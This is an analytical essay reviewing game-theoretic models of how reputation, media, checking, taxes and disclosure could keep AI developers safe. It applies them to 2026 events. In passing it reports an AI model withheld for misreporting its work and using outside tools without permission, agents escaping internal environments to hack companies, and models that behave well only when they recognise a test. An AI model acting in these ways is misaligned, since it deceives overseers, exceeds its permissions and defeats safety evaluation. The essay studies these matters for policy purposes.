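In May 2024, a new AI feature in Google Search suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread through social media and then the press, and Google changed the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such coverage could keep developers acting safely without a regulator.

In the main example, a user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. A developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.1. Users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free outlet that is right 50 percent of the time, or pay 0.1 to follow one that is right 90 percent of the time.

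With these payoffs, a user does best by following the good outlet when between 41 and 82 percent of developers are safe. Below that range, the user does best by never adopting, and above it, by adopting everything without paying for information. A developer does better by being safe if at least 31 percent of users follow the good outlet.

The result is often a cycle. Good journalism makes safety profitable, so most developers become safe and users stop paying for journalism. Unsafe developers then exploit the users who adopt every AI system, which makes good journalism worth paying for again.

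Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies. In 38.6 percent of them, all developers ended up unsafe and no users adopted their systems. Cooperation, measured from 0 to 1 as the average of user adoption and developer safety, was 0.54 across all starting points. Small populations did better because occasional random changes of strategy let them escape the bad outcome.

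Cooperation broke down in the simulations when safety cost more than about 0.25 or the good outlet cost more than about 0.35. The second limit looks high because, with these payoffs, the good outlet is never a user's best choice if it costs more than about 0.21. Cooperation above that level would have to rely on users being slow to abandon the outlet.

The paper treats media coverage as a source of reputation, but the outlet reports only on what the developer is doing now. No record builds up, so a developer's past conduct doesn't help or hurt it later.

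### Trust as checking less often

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as a reduced need to monitor. A user who relies on a chatbot's answers without verifying them trusts it more than one who looks everything up. In the model, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds, and the developer is either safe in all of them or unsafe in all of them. A check reveals which it is, but the user gives up some payoff to make it.

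The next table shows average payoffs per round when a check costs 0.5. Safety costs the developer 0.5 per round, and the penalty for selling an unsafe system is 0.1.

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.5 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round, leave if unsafe | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
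| The same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| The same, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer sells to a checking user in only one round out of ten, so a few such users can give developers across the whole market an incentive to be safe. If everyone else always adopts, safety is more profitable as long as at least about one user in nine checks, even though the penalty is only a fifth of the cost of safety.

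However, each user would prefer to leave the checking to others. If a check lowers a user's payoff by 0.1, blind adoption beats the strategy of trusting after three safe rounds only when more than 93 percent of developers are safe. With a reduction of 0.5, the threshold falls to 48 percent, and with a reduction of 1, blind adoption is always better.

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable:

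- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts, if unsafe AI harms its users.
- Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts, if unsafe AI still benefits its users and the penalty is below the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everyone adopts, if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

The third outcome requires the penalty because nobody checks any more. Even a large penalty doesn't guarantee the third outcome, since the first is stable at any penalty.

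With the penalty at 0.1, simulations of very large populations led to safe development when the cost of checking was low, to cycles when it was 0.5, and to unsafe development without adoption when it was 1. The safe result seems fragile. When developers are safe, users who don't check always earn slightly more than users who do, and by the stability condition above, safety at this penalty can't last once everyone stops checking.

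Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others. Safe development now survived when a check cost 1 but collapsed when it cost 2. When players tried a random strategy 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, because continued experimentation kept users trying several strategies, including some that check.

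### Agents that can start again

These models assume that a bad record stays with whoever earned it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that sells services online and can cheat its customers, abandon its identity and return under a new one. Suppose the agent's good name is worth 1 per period and its discount factor is 0.99. Giving up that name forever would lose the agent 99, but if a new identity can regain the same standing after ten periods, the loss is only about 9.5, and cheating is profitable whenever it brings in more than that. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, though this can also make honest work more expensive. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that even a stable name isn't enough, because an operator can replace the underlying model, instructions,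 tools or memory behind it. The past record may then describe a system that no longer exists, and the threat of a bad rating may not deter the new one. They recommend constraining and monitoring agents while they act instead of rating them afterwards. The long-run player in reputation theory must still be there to bear the consequences of its actions, so a company is a better candidate than an agent that its operator can rename or rebuild.

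### Taxes and tests when developers are optimistic

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models players who look ahead instead of imitating others. One developer decides over two periods how many people may use its AI system. Their use can harm everyone else, and the developer may think this harm less likely than the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

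Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the developer for that harm. Suppose each user gains 10 from the system and pays the developer that much. The regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that each use does 100 of harm to others, for an expected harm of 20. The developer thinks the chance is 5 percent, for an expected harm of 5.

Under a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, the developer expects to pay 5 per user and earn 10, so it releases a system that the regulator would hold back. The tax would work if the developer and the regulator had the same beliefs and the developer could pay in full. If the developer can lose at most its revenue, the tax does not work even when their beliefs match.

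The regulator could instead charge 20 per user, the harm it expects. That removes the profit from immediate release, but the developer may still want to test the system on a limited group to learn whether a full release is worthwhile. If the test reveals the truth, the regulator expects good news with 80 percent probability and the developer expects it with 95 percent, so the developer values testing more. If the chance of learning anything grows with the square root of the number of testers, the paper's formula implies that the developer will expose about 41 percent more people than is best for society.

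A further tax could correct this, but the right size would depend on the developer's beliefs. If the regulator asked about them, the developer would exaggerate its worry to pay less. A single tax rate for all developers can be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low enough by the regulator's own estimate, the developer may release the system to everyone. Otherwise the regulator allows only a test and limits the number of users.
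2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants at least as many users as the limit allows. A more pessimistic developer might test on too few people, and an upper limit wouldn't change that.

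The second stage also depends on everyone seeing the test results, as they do in this model. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that their regulator's task is to generate information that neither side has, rather than to extract information that the developer is hiding. If the developer could keep bad results to itself, the regulator would have no reliable basis for its decision.

### What others can find out about the developer

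| Model | What only the developer knows at first | What others can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Alalawi and colleagues | Whether it chose to be safe | The regulator's reputation |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Whether it chose to be safe | The regulator's reputation in some games, earlier choices in others |
| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Whether it chose to be safe | A report that is right 90 percent of the time |
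| Bashir and colleagues | Whether it chose to be safe | The truth, for the price of a check |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | How risky it believes AI to be | All test results |

In the first four models, a developer that chooses to be safe always produces a safe product. It never has to decide whether to release a system after seeing a worrying or reassuring test result. These models therefore can't be used to distinguish a developer that releases systems only after good results from one that releases equally often regardless of the results. Making that distinction would require a model with private signals, such as Luo and Wolitzky's.

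Bashir and colleagues recommend making it easier to check developers through audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations. This makes sense if a check reveals whether the developer is safe. But users will learn little about safety from a check that reveals only how often the developer releases new systems, however easy it is.

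## Release decisions after private safety tests

In Luo and Wolitzky's signalling result, a manufacturer who privately knows the quality of each batch can earn customers' trust through a public record of warranties. An AI developer that privately learns whether a model passed its safety tests, and then releases or withholds the model, is in a similar position. Luo and Wolitzky do not discuss AI developers, so applying their theorem to release decisions is an inference. How far that inference holds depends on how well real companies fit the theorem's assumptions.

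### A developer with a hidden test

Suppose a developer finishes one new model per period, and 70 percent of models pass the safety test. For simplicity, the test is always right. The developer sees the result and decides whether to release the model. Users see this decision and all earlier ones, but no test results.

User adoption is worth 10 to the developer. Releasing a model costs the developer 1 if it passed the test and 3 if it failed. The extra cost might come from emergency repairs or legal trouble. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control. Users gain 1 from adopting a safe model and lose 4 from adopting an unsafe one, so they adopt only if at least 80 percent of releases are safe. A withheld model is worth 0 to everyone.

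If the game were played only once and users were sure to adopt, the developer would release every model, including failed ones, giving up 3 to gain 10 on each failed model. But then only 70 percent of releases would be safe, so users would not adopt. In the developer's best one-shot equilibrium, users adopt 30 percent of the time and the developer earns 1.4 on average.

In the repeated game, compare three rules that each release 70 percent of models:

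| Models released | Safe share of releases | Average release cost | Developer's payoff if users adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only | 100% | 0.70 | 6.30 |
| 70% at random | 70% | 1.12 | 5.88 |
| All failures and four passes in seven | 57% | 1.30 | 5.70 |

Releasing a failed model in place of one that passed lowers the developer's payoff by 2, whatever users do. A rational developer with a 70 percent release rate therefore releases only models that passed, and users who know the developer's incentives can infer this from the rate alone. Suppose users assign positive probability to a commitment type that always releases exactly the models that pass, and zero probability to any other commitment type with the same release rate. A patient developer is then guaranteed a payoff of almost 6.3 in every equilibrium.

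The conclusion reverses if releasing a failed model costs less than releasing one that passed. If a release cost 0.5 after a fail and still 1 after a pass, the developer would release models that passed only if it also released every model that failed. At most 70 percent of its releases would then be safe, so users would never adopt. If users were almost certain that the developer was rational, it would earn almost nothing in every equilibrium, however patient it was.

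As in the warranty example, the signalling result can also fail if adoption is worth more after a bad test. A model might fail its tests because it is more capable, which would also make it worth more to the developer. If that premium were above 2, a trusted developer would prefer to release models that failed, and the signalling result would no longer apply.

### The most profitable reputation

The developer would rather have a reputation for being less than fully cautious. Users will still adopt if one release in five is unsafe, so the developer can release after every passed test and after 7/12 (about 58 percent) of failed ones. Compared with full caution, this raises its payoff from 6.3 to about 7.5 and lowers users' average gain from 0.7 to zero.

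Luo and Wolitzky leave open the question of when the best signalling strategy is monotone. It is monotone in this example because the developer randomises only after a fail, so their theorem also applies to it. If users think the developer might be a type that releases slightly less than 58 percent of failures, a patient developer can count on earning almost 7.5. Full caution in every period would earn less than that, so it can't be the developer's equilibrium behaviour.

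A regulator could insist on a higher standard than users do:

| Required safe share of releases | Failures released | Overall release rate | Developer's payoff | Users' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 87.5% | 7.53 | 0 |
| 90% | 26% | 77.8% | 6.84 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 12% | 73.7% | 6.56 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0% | 70.0% | 6.30 | 0.70 |

In principle, a regulator could enforce any of these standards without seeing any test results by capping the overall release rate, because the developer would release models that passed before any that failed. This works like Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas on reports. But the regulator would have to know the pass rate, and the developer could get around the cap by training weak models it never meant to release and counting them as withheld. The table also leaves out harm to people who don't use the model, which the taxes discussed earlier are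 meant to cover.

### How well developers fit the model

A patient player needs enough decisions to establish a record. Users who decline to adopt must think that at least 20 percent of releases failed their safety tests. A rational developer releases whatever passed before anything that failed, so these users must expect a release rate of at least 87.5 percent. A fully cautious developer releases only 70 percent. By Gossner's argument, if users initially assign a 1 percent probability to the developer being this cautious type, they will make an error this large in at most 43 decisions on average. That is far below the general limit of 921 periods calculated earlier, but a company that makes four release decisions a year would still need almost 11 years to make 43.

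The next table shows the guarantee for a developer that values payoffs a year from now 10 percent less than payoffs today.

| Release decisions per year | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 4.1 |
| 52 | 5.7 |

With four decisions a year, the guarantee is barely above the 1.4 that the developer could earn in the one-shot game. These guarantees are worst cases, and the developer would earn much more if users started out trusting it. The theorem requires a new, independent test result for each decision. Counting every minor update as a decision conflicts with this requirement because updates to one model share many of its flaws. Even a wholly new model often inherits data and training methods from the last one.

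Withheld models pose a more basic problem. Suppose one developer trains ten models in a year and releases the seven that pass, while another trains seven and releases them all. Outsiders who hear only about releases see seven from each. They should trust only the first developer, because on average just 70 percent of the second's releases are safe. Luo and Wolitzky assume that the public record identifies the action. Here it doesn't, since a month without a release could mean the developer withheld a model or had none ready.

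Even a complete list of decisions is hard to interpret when tests change. A release rate of 90 percent could come from a cautious developer whose models now pass 90 percent of the time, or from one whose models still pass 70 percent of the time and who releases two-thirds of those that fail, so that only 78 percent of its releases are safe. The theorem assumes that observers know how often each test result occurs.

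Users must also know how likely a model that passes is to be safe. If fewer than 80 percent of the models that passed were safe, users should avoid even a developer that released only models that passed. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts makes both problems worse, since it raises the pass rate and makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Outsiders may also not know what the tests measure. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI systems but chose not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

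The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because unsafe releases sometimes cause harm that everyone can see. Suppose a public incident follows one unsafe release in five and never follows a safe one. A developer that released 70 percent of its models at random would have an incident in 4.2 percent of periods, or about once in 24 decisions. A single incident would show that it wasn't fully cautious. At four decisions a year, however, the first incident would take about six years on average, and it might be serious.

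Users are fairly close to the theorem's short-run players, since one user can do little to influence a large company's future conduct. A regulator, however, deals with the same few companies for years. It might block a safe model today to influence what a company does next year, or a company might fear a punishment that it has never triggered. If the regulator sees only releases, a rational developer still has no reason to release costly failures in place of passes, because Luo and Wolitzky's argument about undetectable deviations also covers games with several long-run players. Their payoff guarantee does not extend to those games. But a regulator may not need to infer test results from releases if the law lets it demand them.

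### OpenAI withholds a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Zeff's *Wall Street Journal* article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for this reason. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

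Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about its release rule. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same month. Suppose we apply the example's numbers and treat these as four independent decisions. Three releases and one withheld model rule out a developer that releases everything. But they raise the odds that the developer is fully cautious, rather than one that releases 58 percent of the models that fail its tests,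 by a factor of only about 1.2. They don't change the odds between a fully cautious developer and one that withholds 30 percent of its models at random.

Jain's explanation adds more because it describes the test results. It also implies that the predecessor, which OpenAI released, did better in the same two areas. This fits a company that releases the model with better test results and withholds the one with worse results. Poor commercial prospects are a less likely reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, since Zeff reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the threshold and decided what to tell reporters.

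These failures would also have bothered paying customers, who don't want software that misreports its work or uses other services without permission. Releasing a model that failed in this way therefore plausibly costs the developer more than releasing a good one, as the theorem requires. This assumption is less secure when the danger falls mainly on people other than the customer. A customer might never notice that a model could help a stranger plan an attack, and might even prefer that model because it is more capable.

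A withheld model can still do harm, although the example assumes it can't. Hiscott and colleagues describe agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A developer's release record doesn't show how it uses its models internally. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but internal safety is even harder for outsiders to check than release decisions.

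### Anthropic's pause commitments

A developer can also announce its rule in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company says it needs as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company removed its unilateral pause commitments from the policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that this change became one of the main charges against the company in November.

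Observers who had thought Anthropic might be committed to stopping after a bad result, even if its rivals continued, can now rule that type out. They might still think it possible that the company stops only when its rivals do. That rule is harder to verify, because releasing a model after a failed test could be consistent with it if the rivals hadn't stopped either.

A developer can drop a promise without releasing an unsafe model. It could also leave a strict promise on its website and privately ignore it, whereas openly withdrawing a promise it no longer intends to keep at least gives outsiders accurate information. The change is evidence about how Anthropic expects to act after a future bad result, but outsiders can't tell from it which results came before the company's past releases.

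*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say that it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The first signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

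Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already defended the company's approach in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that refusing to build AI would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He said Anthropic had therefore tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and that it must now make its models more capable at a slower pace.

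This dispute is largely about Anthropic's payoffs, which the theorem assumes observers already know. If the company would lose more by releasing a dangerous model than by releasing a safe one, its release record can support trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in the announcement of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Such a company might value a lead over its rivals enough to prefer releasing a powerful model that had failed its tests. Observers can't tell from the release record which description is right, since both kinds of company could release models equally often.

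### Disclosure and outside testing

Outsiders have less need to guess at private test results when developers must disclose them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside testing. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they withhold, but they must regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

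The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. The code also calls for independent evaluation, with some exceptions. These duties mostly inform the AI Office, so users must trust it to act on what it learns. This moves part of the reputation problem from the developer to the regulator.

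*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

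The measures differ in what they let others see:

| Source of information | Test results | Developer's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Product launches | None | Releases only |
| OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own summary | One withheld model |
| California's release reports | The company's own summary | Releases only |
| Reports under the EU code | More detail, for the AI Office | Models meant for the European market |
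| Outside tests in Amodei's plan | Results that the company didn't produce | Depends on which models the testers receive |
| Embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan | Internal results, for the evaluators | Releases and withheld models |
| The proposed wait | None | Internal use, if someone inside can check it |

Summaries written by the developer reveal less than they seem to. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to a passage in Amodei's September essay where he wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A published result is therefore partly another action by the developer. Users can treat silence about a test as a bad sign if everyone knows the developer ran it, but not if they have never heard of the test. Embedded evaluators would know which tests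 the developer ran, but the public benefits only if the evaluators can report what they find or stop a release.

In the example, observers who see only which models are released can never distinguish a cautious developer from one that releases 70 percent of models at random. If evaluators published every result after the decision, the random developer would release a failure or withhold a pass in 42 percent of periods, so observers would see its first mistake after two or three decisions on average. Observers who see only releases need about 22 decisions from a cautious developer before the odds that it is cautious, rather than a laxer developer that releases 58 percent of failures, rise tenfold. With published results, the laxer developer would expose itself after about six decisions.

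The timing of disclosure also matters. If users learn past test results but not the current one, they can check the developer's release rule, but the developer's most profitable rule still releases 58 percent of the models that fail. Given a suitable commitment type, the older reputation theorems would guarantee a patient developer the payoff from that rule, and users would again gain nothing. If users see a reliable result for the current model before adopting it, they can refuse every model that failed. The developer then does best by releasing only models that pass, which earns it 6.3 and gives users 0.7. This works from the first release and requires no reputation.
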